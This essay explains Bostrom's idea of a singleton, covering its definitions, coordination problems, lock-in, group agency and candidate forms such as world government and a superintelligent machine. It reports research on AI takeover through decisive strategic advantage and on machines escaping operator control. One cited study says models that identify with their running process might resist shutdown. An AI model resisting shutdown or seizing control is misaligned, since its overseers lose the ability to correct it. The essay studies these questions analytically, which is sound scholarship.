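# The Singleton: What It Is, What Forms It Can Take and What Would Make It Permanent

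## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. The concept is much broader than world government, and Bostrom argued in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that this breadth is useful. Some problems can be solved only if the whole world acts together, and a species that can solve them may develop very differently in the long run from one that cannot, whatever kind of institution gives it the ability.

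### The definition and its versions

In that note, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, Bostrom gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The top-level agency is any person, body, machine or rule-governed collective whose decisions no other power in the domain can override.

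A singleton must be able both to defeat any challenger and to control matters such as taxes and borders. The owner of a fleet of orbiting weapons might be able to destroy any challenger, but would not be a singleton without the power to raise a tax or settle a border. A world treasury might collect taxes from every state for decades, but it would not be a singleton either if one of those states could build a better army and stop paying.

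Bostrom had earlier used the term more loosely. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level of organization. Under this definition, a single power qualifies however weak it is. If a catastrophe left only one chiefdom on Earth, its chief would qualify, even if the next famine would end the chief's rule. The paper treats strength as a condition for stability. A stable singleton must lack external competitors and must also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. In 2005 Bostrom made the ability to defeat challengers part of the definition, which excludes the weak chief.

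*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on machine intelligence, gives the third version, in which the defining characteristic of a singleton is that the agency can solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom had already called this ability the one essential property that all singletons share, but using it as the definition changes which cases count. A strong set of global norms qualifies if it includes effective provisions for its own enforcement, and so does an alien overlord. A tyrant who can crush every rival but cannot stop the provinces from overfishing a shared sea becomes a doubtful case. A group of states that reliably solves every problem by bargaining is also doubtful, because it is unclear whether the states make up one agency. The book's sixth chapter, which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises, uses the word in a less demanding sense, for an actor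 that is well coordinated internally and has no opponents.

The 2005 wording is the easiest of these to apply, because one can ask whether an actual regime could put down a rebellion or redraw a border. It is much harder to judge in advance whether the regime could solve every major coordination problem.

### Coordination problems

A coordination problem is a situation in which agents who choose separately reach an outcome that they all like less than one they could reach together. The first example on Bostrom's list is an arms race. To use invented figures, suppose that states A and B each have an income of 10 and that an arsenal costs 3. A state that arms alone can extort 5 from the other, but if both arm, they deter each other and extort nothing.

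| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 12 |
| **A arms** | A gets 12, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B disarms, A gets 12 by arming and 10 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 7 by arming and 5 by disarming. A therefore gains 2 by arming whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both arm and end up with 7 each when they could have had 10. Neither government has made a mistake, but together they have spent 6 units on weapons without fighting a war.

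An agency with authority over both states can change these payoffs. If it fines a state 3 units for arming, arming yields 9 against a disarmed neighbour and 4 against an armed one, while disarming yields 10 and 5, so each state does better to disarm. Any fine above 2 is enough if inspectors catch every violation; if they catch only half, the fine must exceed 4. The agency must also be able to collect the fine from a newly armed state, so its ability to coordinate the two depends on its supremacy. Bostrom warns that some singletons would add costly layers of bureaucracy. In this example, each state should accept a tax of less than 3 to maintain the agency and refuse a higher one.

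Two states can sometimes both disarm without an enforcer. If they face the same choice every year, and each disarms only for as long as the other does, a state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later year. A government gains nothing overall by cheating if it gives each year at least 40 per cent of the weight of the year before. The arrangement fails if a one-year head start is enough to win permanently, and Bostrom lists a decisive technological lead of that kind among the dangers. He claims only that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

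The 2004 paper describes a slower form of competition. Bostrom imagines a future in which people run as software, copy themselves freely, and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because this is profitable. Those who still spend time on humour, love and games are outcompeted by those who do not. A country could protect them by taxing the outsourcing, but it would then produce less than its rivals and they would outgrow it, so selection would operate among countries instead of individuals. Private donations would not provide enough protection either. A million people may want such lives to continue into the far future, but each sees that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

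Bostrom concludes that only a power with no external competitors could sustain the policy indefinitely. This conclusion is conditional, since he does not claim that evolution will take this course. He also considers how the less competitive might survive an open struggle by joining the winning side in an alliance that no member can later leave. But an alliance that enforces laws on all its members worldwide is itself a kind of singleton, and the parties would have reached it in a more wasteful and dangerous way.

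### How far the domain reaches

Whether a regime is a singleton depends partly on its surroundings. Bostrom points out that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

A regime can become a singleton, or stop being one, because of events elsewhere. Suppose a world government rules Earth and a settlement on Mars depends on it for spare parts. Because the settlement is not independent, the government may well be a singleton. Once the settlement can supply and defend itself, the government is no longer a singleton, even though nothing on Earth has changed.

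A singleton that spread to other stars would bring this risk on itself, because its orders would take years to arrive. Bostrom suggests that it could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, require colonizers to pass that desire on to their descendants, and tighten the checks as technology improved. Or it could delay colonization until it had the means of control. Bostrom considers this fundamentally a technical problem. He may be right, but his solution assumes that the singleton could keep the desires of distant beings unchanged for millions of years, which is most of the difficulty.

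### Good, bad and barely visible singletons

The definition allows a singleton to be good or bad. When a single state goes bad today, competitors overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can learn from more successful societies. Bostrom observes that none of these processes would limit the damage in a bad singleton. The 2004 paper argues in favour of a singleton but ends by warning that creating one may raise the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

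*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how to improve the long-term future, describes a thought experiment in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this cause from 1 per cent to zero this century, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If an unimpaired future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. The percentages are stipulated, and a risk of extinction above 5 per cent would make accepting the better choice. Still, the example shows that a singleton can solve the problem it was created to solve and yet lower the expected value of the future.

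A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Bostrom also describes a singleton in the form of a superintelligent machine, one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It would guarantee security and a few other background conditions but otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom adds that such a singleton could tolerate novelty and experiment because it could still step in later if a development turned malignant.

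A singleton must be able to control taxation and territory, but it need not use that ability. One that levies no tax still qualifies if it could levy one and nobody could prevent it. People living under it might learn that it exists only when one of them tried something it would not allow. An outside observer would also have trouble detecting it, since a long peace under a singleton that rarely intervened could look much like a long peace without one.

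### Lock-in

Bostrom thinks that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever. Later writers call this kind of permanence "lock-in", though they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, uses the idea of lock-in to explain existential catastrophe. Ord describes lock-in generally as key aspects of civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. In his account, humanity loses its potential when it gets "locked into a bad set of futures". The three possibilities are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

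*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in through uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The paper avoids defining lock-in by somebody's ability to make a change, because that would require saying whose ability counts and which options that party has. For example, the makers of a ruling machine might design it to dislike certain reforms. Change would be easy in one sense, since nobody would stop the machine from introducing those reforms, but it would never happen.

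The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations but still treats things like the weather as random. If this observer gave each of four constitutions a 25 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run, and then gave one of them a 97 per cent chance after a war, the war was a lock-in event. Human extinction is also a lock-in event. A wave of space colonization by independent groups that makes global coordination permanently infeasible is one too, because it ensures that there will be no singleton.

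Before value lock-in, powerful actors might come to adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. They concede that their approach does not distinguish a ruler who rashly entrenches a first guess from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

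The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best available definition of lock-in but finds the term awkward. There is no clear line for how much uncertainty is "notable". If the observer's 25 per cent had risen gradually to 97 over a century, no particular year would be the year of lock-in. The term also suggests a society that has stopped changing. MacAskill's counterexample is a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

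MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably alter the expected value of the future. This definition avoids the puzzle about who is able to escape from what. Because the effects must alter expected value, a permanent change that left the world neither better nor worse would not count, although it could under Finnveden and colleagues' definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* keeps the term "lock-in" and applies it to civilization's entry into a state, or the basin of attraction of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The basin is the set of conditions from which civilization would drift into that state, so lock-in may occur long before civilization reaches the state itself.

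*what is lock in*, an overview by the group Formation Research, defines lock-in broadly, as any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, such as the Great Wall of China. It also reports an earlier definition, from Riedel in 2021, that starts from Bostrom's concept of a singleton. Under that definition, the values of a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) are locked in if they do not change over time.

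A singleton looks like the extreme case of lock-in because one agency decides for the whole domain, so fixing its values fixes the course of everything under it. It also has no rivals to overtake it or, as MacAskill says of a one-world government, to press it to change. However, a singleton might still revise its own aims, and a world without one might still settle into a fixed course.

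## How unified must a world order be to count as one agency?

Bostrom's definition puts few limits on what can count as an agency. If all advanced cultures come to accept the same values, even those values, together with everyone who holds them, count as one. But the term is useful only if some worlds don't qualify. An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by Pablo requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent", but doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be.

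Without some restriction, any world would count as one agency. An observer could describe a hundred warring states as one agent whose goal is exactly the history they produce, and no event could refute the description. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make a similar point mathematically. They treat an agent as something that always picks a strategy that maximises its utility, a number for how well an outcome meets its goals. If every outcome has the same utility, every strategy maximises it, so anything is an agent. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two situations. This condition excludes the empty cases but is still easy to meet. A world order would meet it if, for example, it would change its weapons policy once the old one stopped working.

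### What makes a group an agent

*Group Agency* (2011), a book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets a higher standard. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's later version of the theory the most systematic recent account of collective agency. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings in line with both. For a government, an intelligence assessment might serve as the belief, a strategic plan as the goal, and the army and civil service as the means of acting.

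List argues that some groups are agents because the best explanations of their behaviour need to treat them that way. Economists model firms as profit maximisers, and students of the Cold War model it as a game between two players. Ascribing goals to the pedestrians on a street as a group explains nothing. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. When workers strike, or villagers jointly provide a public good, they may share an intention and all benefit, but the agents are still the individuals. By the same reasoning, if every state cut its military budget in the same year because each expected the others to do so, there might still be some two hundred agents and no singleton.

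A singleton's members could disagree and still form one agent. List allows for deep and lasting power struggles inside a group agent, as long as explaining the group's overall behavior still requires treating it as an agent. However, the singleton's institutions would have to turn many conflicting opinions into one set of beliefs and goals, which is difficult.

### The discursive dilemma

Imagine that three great powers govern the world through a council. They have agreed to use force if and only if there is a threat and force would remove it. They vote on each question separately.

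| | There is a threat | Force would remove it | Use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Power B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Power C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The council's answers are inconsistent, even though each power's own answers are consistent. It votes two to one that there is a threat, two to one that force would remove it, and two to one against using force. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) named the general problem the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

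Changing the voting rule would not help if the council still treats all powers alike and all questions alike, because its answer to a question can then depend only on how many powers say yes. In the table, two powers accept each of the statements "there is a threat", "force would remove it" and "do not use force", so the council must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, it goes to war despite concluding that there is no threat and that force would not work.

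List and Pettit prove this in general. They show that no procedure can accept every combination of individually rational opinions, give no member special weight, treat all propositions alike and still always yield a complete and consistent set of group judgments. This holds even if the group considers only two independent propositions and their combination. List (2009) reports in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority voting can produce contradictions whenever the agenda contains three or more statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. A world council's agenda would almost certainly contain such statements.

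The questions can come up at different meetings. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer. A council that governed for centuries would accumulate many such commitments.

Some patterns of disagreement still give consistent majority opinions. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end, the majority always agrees with the middle member and is as consistent as that member. The three powers in the table cannot form such a line, because each is alone on one of the questions and would have to stand at one of the two ends. If power C thought there was no threat and force was useless, the order A, B, C would work and the council would adopt B's opinions. The inconsistency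 therefore comes from the way the disagreements cut across one another, and two hostile blocs may produce less of it than three moderate powers.

### Ways out and what they cost

The council could vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but it would then go to war against the wishes of two of its three members. In List and Pettit's example of a workplace vote with three premises, this procedure imposes a pay sacrifice that every worker opposes. A council that added "the losses are bearable" as a third premise could similarly start a war that none of its members wanted. The members must also agree on which questions to decide first, and one member's premise may be another's conclusion.

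Voting on premises also rewards dishonesty. Power B believes there is a threat but opposes the war. If B votes "no threat", the first premise fails by two votes to one and there is no war. B gets the outcome it wants, but the council's official belief about the threat is one that only power C holds.

Alternatively, the council could stay consistent by always adopting its chair's opinions, though List calls this kind of solution degenerate and unappealing. If A holds the chair there is a war, and if B or C holds it there is none. In a milder version, the chair has a say only when the votes conflict, and its rulings can be appealed, much as company directors keep a firm's decisions coherent under the threat of a shareholder revolt. But conflicts are the cases that matter most here. If the chair settles every serious conflict and no other power can overturn its rulings, the chair is the top-level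 agency and the council only advises it.

A fixed constitution could settle the matter in advance. It might forbid force in all circumstances, which would be consistent but would ignore the members' beliefs. Or it might require a special majority. List and Pettit report that contradictions disappear if each decision needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of questions. With three questions the council needs more than two thirds, which among three powers means all of them. The powers in the table don't all agree on any question, so they would reach no judgment. The more linked questions a government faces, the closer this rule comes to requiring unanimity. A council of fifteen would need 11 votes per decision with three questions and 14 with ten.

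Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members never adapt their strategies to changes in anyone else's strategy or in how the world works. An order run entirely by officials with unalterable instructions might last a long time, but on this account it would be closer to a mechanism than to an agency. If the powers can amend the constitution, they need a way to decide on amendments, and the same dilemma applies to that procedure.

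Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to real councils. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that List and Pettit's conditions are neither natural descriptions of how groups judge nor natural standards for how they should. Diplomats who saw the table above would probably keep talking until somebody changed position or traded a vote. Even so, the result shows that a council must give some member or some question special treatment whenever its members' opinions would otherwise combine into an inconsistent set of judgments. A council with no settled way to do this can be a single agency only while its members happen to agree.

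### A test for a single agency

These conditions suggest asking whether a world order can choose among global outcomes, carry out its choice, and stay consistent when its members disagree. To choose, the order must have beliefs and goals as a whole, and its actions must depend on what happens. It can change course and still be consistent enough, as when a government bans a weapon and later permits it because of new evidence. But a government is not consistent enough if different majorities lead it to ban the weapon while paying for the factories that make it.

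A council of five powers that together command all the world's armies, each with a veto, could carry out any decision it made, since nobody else could resist. But if the five disagreed about a spreading war or a new weapon, the council would make no decision. List and Pettit describe such a group as being in "suspended animation", and the United Nations Security Council comes close to this when a permanent member casts a veto. A deadlocked council has chosen the status quo only if its members preferred it to the alternatives or had agreed on it as the rule for such cases. Otherwise, the status quo may be everybody's second worst outcome and continue only because there is no procedure for replacing it. Even if the five always united to crush newcomers, the council would fail the test, because it could defend its supremacy without being able to govern.

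A world federation can count as one agency despite much more disagreement. Its provinces might argue for decades over migration, and some might lose vote after vote, as long as a legislature still reaches decisions, a court resolves conflicts between its laws, and the losing provinces cannot withhold their taxes or recall their troops. The federation may leave schools and languages to the provinces if it could take back control of them. If a province can leave with its army when it loses an important vote, the federation's choices hold only while that province consents, and the world has at least two powers at the top.

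The market economy is a harder case because it behaves somewhat like an agent. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, builders switch to aluminium and mines reopen, as if somebody had planned the response. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that one might intuitively treat a market of buyers and sellers as a collective agent, even though its members have different objectives. By a purely predictive standard, it may well be one. But a market has no procedure for comparing a world with an arms race to a world without one and choosing the second. If an arms race began, sellers would supply weapons to both sides. Traders can lobby for a disarmament treaty, but then a government makes the choice. A global market without a government above it therefore fails the test, however orderly it is.

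The test also applies to states that solve every problem by bargaining. They make up one agency, whatever they call themselves, if their talks always end in a decision that binds even the states that object. Always having agreed in the past is not enough if any state could still walk away, because it may only mean that no state has wanted to leave yet.

### The objection from degrees

All three questions can have partial answers. An order might choose well on security and badly on climate, carry out nine decisions in ten, and contradict itself once a decade. If agency comes in degrees, it is hard to see how there could ever be exactly one agency at the top, and "singleton" would have no sharp boundary.

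An experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how one might measure degrees of unity. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefited from pollution at home but disliked pollution worldwide, and each country voted on its own pollution level. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the result with every citizen as a separate player. They then tried to predict the same result by treating each country as a single agent with its own goals, and compared this prediction with a simple forecast that nothing would change.

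The single-agent model cut the prediction error by 95.0 per cent when voters had to pay for the effect of their votes on others, and by 88.6 per cent when the median vote won. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the simple forecast. Each country still had one decision-maker at all times, but nobody could know in advance whose goals would count, so a single person at the top does not guarantee a unified agency. These figures are only a proof of concept. A random procedure is hard to predict in any case, and the model allowed countries only one particular kind of goal.

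One reply is to focus on whether a world order can solve global coordination problems, an ability Bostrom treats as essential. We can ask whether a federation can stop an arms race without knowing exactly how close it is to being a single agent. This ability also comes in degrees, since orders can differ in how many problems they solve and how reliably they solve them. The boundary is therefore still vague, but so are the boundaries of many useful words, such as "state" and "democracy".

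Even small shortfalls in unity can matter. If a world order faces ten major coordination problems and has a 90 per cent chance of solving each, independently of the others, its chance of solving all ten is only about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent for each problem, the chance of solving all ten is about 90 per cent. One failure may end the order if the unsolved problem is an arms race that gives a member the means to break away. Two orders that look almost equally unified in an ordinary year could therefore have very different chances of lasting over a long period.

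Some cases are doubtful, such as a tyrant who cannot stop the provinces from overfishing or a loose league with excellent fishing treaties. Saying which problems such an order can solve, and against whose opposition, is more informative than insisting that it either is or isn't one agency.

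## What forms can a singleton with a central authority take?

The most familiar candidates for a singleton have a central authority whose decisions bind everyone else. This authority might be a superintelligent machine, a world government, or a coalition of powers with no rivals left. All three could meet Bostrom's definition, but each is likely to fall short of it in a different way.

### A superintelligent machine

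When a machine is the top-level agency, decisions come from its own goals and reasoning, and nobody can countermand them. Many forecasts of dominance through AI instead put the machine's operators in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies a school of expert opinion it calls the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build a superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. The doctrine assumes that the operators can keep the system under control, in which case the top-level agency is the government or company that gives the orders. The machine itself becomes the top-level agency only if its operators lose control of it or deliberately build it so that nobody can override it.

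Such a machine would gain its supremacy through what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online guide to the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, defines this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an agent has this advantage depends on its situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant agent may have to withstand present and future attacks. A machine that could wipe out all its rivals but would be destroyed in the process does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

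In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Even a short lead can become decisive if progress accelerates. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 per cent more capable. If the leader's capability starts to double every month, six months later it is 64 times as capable as the follower, although the follower is still only six months behind. The lead also depends on how quickly ideas leak and on whether a government seizes the leader's gains.

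The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in the same guide, doubts that any project will get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread, because a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling its invention than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. A reader replied that a project does not need most of the world's output if it can control the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. This is a fair point, since the definition requires the power to defeat challengers, not a majority of income. But Christiano thinks governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to seize theirs.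 Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that one project could gain the advantage even without a sudden jump.

An agent with a decisive strategic advantage must still use it to form a singleton. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not form one, though KatjaGrace's readers disagree about whether it could have. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back would not restrain a machine. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help. A machine that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would take the bet at any odds better than even. Not every machine would necessarily have such goals, and one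 that greatly valued what it already had might be as cautious as a person.

Besides defeating rivals, the machine would also need effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. This second task seems small in Bostrom's example of a machine that enforces only a few background conditions. He warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and meddlesome, as large bureaucracies often are. He suggests that the machine might even increase the diversity of the society beneath it if that served its goals.

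However, a machine that rarely intervened would still need extensive abilities. Suppose its only rule was that nobody may build a weapon capable of killing everyone. It would have to know what was happening in every laboratory, tell a vaccine programme from a weapons programme, and stop the weapons programme in time. If a province hid a laboratory, the machine would have to be able to enter without the province's permission. A machine with these abilities could probably also do things its rule didn't require, such as collecting taxes.

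### One agent or millions of copies?

A machine that governed the world would probably run as a very large number of copies. However, KatjaGrace points out that an AI program could surpass the rest of humanity in total ability and still have no strategic advantage. If its maker sold adapted versions to thousands of organisations, each would work for its buyer, and the world would remain as divided as before.

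*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' systems, and somewhere along the chain one of them authorises a crime. The original and its copies might count as eighteen agents or only one. They can't be counted by their hardware, because a single conversation can move among chips around the world. For legal purposes, the paper proposes separating agents by their goals, so that one agent is a persistent unit with stable, coherent goals. By this standard, even a million copies could be one agent if they shared an aim, while copies with opposed aims would be separate agents.

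*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the most detailed account of how copies could stay united. It concerns emulations, software models detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. An emulation superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Operators would save an emulation when it is rested and alert, copy it whenever a short job comes up, and delete the copy once the job is done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, which self-interested emulations would try to escape.

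The same procedure could produce trustworthy officials. Before using a saved emulation, the superorganism could test copies of it in staged situations and inspect their software until it was confident of their loyalty. It could then make billions of copies to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, perhaps with one official for every other resident. The copies' values might change with experience, so the superorganism would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman observes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

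Identical copies do not automatically share an aim. If an ambitious person is copied, each copy may want to be in charge, and their shared ambition then makes them rivals. Shulman gives two reasons why copies might still cooperate. First, some emulations might not regard deletion as death, because the people they were copied from believed that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards this view, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Second, an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make those copies care about one another, since it would value them all equally.

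Experiments suggest that a language model that recognises a copy of itself will not necessarily cooperate with it. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a repeated game in which each player could contribute to a common pool, and told some of them that they were playing against themselves. Telling them this appeared to raise cooperation in some cases and lower it in others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models protect whichever of their attributes they identify with. A system that identified with its objective might accept a shutdown if another copy would carry on the work, while one that identified with its own running process might resist. These are small tests on systems that have no governing power, but they indicate that the unity of a population of copies depends on how their makers train them.

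Copies with the same goals can also disagree about facts. Three copies stationed in different regions might see different evidence and vote as the three powers did in the council's inconsistent decision about using force. The copies' disagreement would be easier to resolve, because copies that reason alike and trust one another should reach the same conclusion once they pool their evidence. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, note that digital agents can exchange information very quickly and that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

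Resetting the copies erases what they have learned along with any change in their values. A superorganism that governed for a century would have to update its saved states from time to time, or its officials would know nothing of recent events except what they could read before each shift. Each update could change the copies' values. Whoever approves the next saved state controls the goals of the whole army and police force, and so would be the top-level agency. If two groups of copies could each approve their own version, the superorganism could split.

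Arbel and colleagues offer another reason to expect unity. They propose corporations that humans would own and AI systems would run. The AI systems would need money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would share control only with systems whose goals matched their own. Corporations that chose badly would go bankrupt, leaving only the coherent ones. A singleton has no competitors, so competition would not eliminate a badly organised one. It would have to detect disunity through its own audits, which would also be carried out by copies.

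### The case against one dominant machine

A singleton could consist of many AI systems if one agent set the objectives for all of them. Several recent works argue that advanced AI will not take the form of a single dominant system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might search for news, a second extract figures from company filings, a third analyse the trend, and a fourth assign the tasks and write the summary. The best available model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and a market of many different systems grows up. Part of this case rests on how uneven the skills of individual models were in 2025, and it weakens as single models become more capable. The argument from cost would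 remain, but a central authority can divide work among many systems, as a world government would divide it among many workers.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of one giant mind "almost certainly wrong". They point out that language, writing and bureaucracy increased human intelligence by connecting people, without improving individual brains. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate something like a debate among several points of view while solving a problem, and that strengthening this pattern improves accuracy. If they are right, a superintelligence would be more like a society than a single mind. But a society can be a single agency, as List and Pettit's work on group agents shows. Evans and colleagues also say that a corporation or state acts with a collective agency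 that no member fully controls. Their argument therefore counts against a machine with one undivided mind but leaves open whether the world will have one highest authority. They also recommend that AI systems in different branches of government check one another, which would be unnecessary if intelligence could never concentrate.

A different objection is that a dominant machine would fail at governing. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually train AI as if the world does not react to it. In the standard model, the chance that action *a* turns situation *s* into situation *s′* is a fixed number, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Once a system is in use, people and other machines adapt to it, so this chance depends on the system's own policy. For example, if a machine learned from old tax returns that boat owners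 hide income and audited them all, they would start renting boats instead of owning them, and the audits would stop catching them. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to break it. They add that people resist or evade arrangements they regard as illegitimate.

This argument bears mainly on the second of Bostrom's two powers, effective control. Even an invincible machine might collect less tax every year. But the paper also notes that AI systems can change policy in days, while an organisation would need months, so a machine might close loopholes faster than people could find them. The argument applies only in part to a machine that learned among agents who resisted it.

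The spread of cheap AI may be a greater obstacle. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect suppliers of such work to become interchangeable. A machine that was supreme because of a particular ability would therefore have a few years before many others could afford the same ability, unless it stayed ahead or prevented them from using it. They make an exception for contests between adversaries, such as attack and defence in cyberspace, where only the newest models may be good enough. A lead might last there, particularly if AI systems sped up the research that produced their successors.

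In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead in public models, and the best freely downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. If progress is steady, leads of this size would not give anyone a decisive advantage.

### A world government

A world government would make its decisions through offices, with rules for who may hold them. The usual test for such a body comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may still use force, as nightclub guards do, but only as far as the state permits. A world government would pass Weber's test if it claimed that no province, company or party anywhere could rightfully use force without its permission, and if this claim generally held in practice.

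Weber's test differs slightly from Bostrom's definition. Weber requires legitimacy, which a machine or a conqueror could do without if its power were great enough. Bostrom requires the ability to prevent any threat to the agency's supremacy. Many states that pass Weber's test lack this ability, because a government with an accepted monopoly of force can still lose power to its own generals. To be a singleton, a world government therefore needs the monopoly, since otherwise somebody else could rightfully wage war, but it must also be able to keep its own army obedient.

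In a unitary world republic, citizens would elect one legislature whose laws applied everywhere, and local authorities would have only the powers it gave them. The republic would raise taxes directly and command the only army. A change of ruling party would not threaten its supremacy, since the new rulers would hold office under the same constitution. Even a vote to split the republic into separate countries would be an exercise of its authority if it followed the republic's procedures. The danger would come from officials who refused to accept the result of a vote. The republic would need an army strong enough to put down any rebellion, but organised so that its commanders could not start one.

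A world federation would divide authority between the centre and its members, and the constitution would protect the members' share. Its central institutions might decide questions of war, weapons and trade while the members ran schools and courts. The members may keep so much power that the federation is not a singleton. Between 1781 and 1789 the American Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not levy a tax, so its decisions depended on the states' willingness to pay. A world federation this weak would resemble a standing conference of governments. To be a singleton, a federation needs its own revenue, forces stronger than any its members could combine against it, and a court or legislature with the final word on the limits of central authority. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could do without a centrally controlled army, but he still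 requires its decisions to bind every member.

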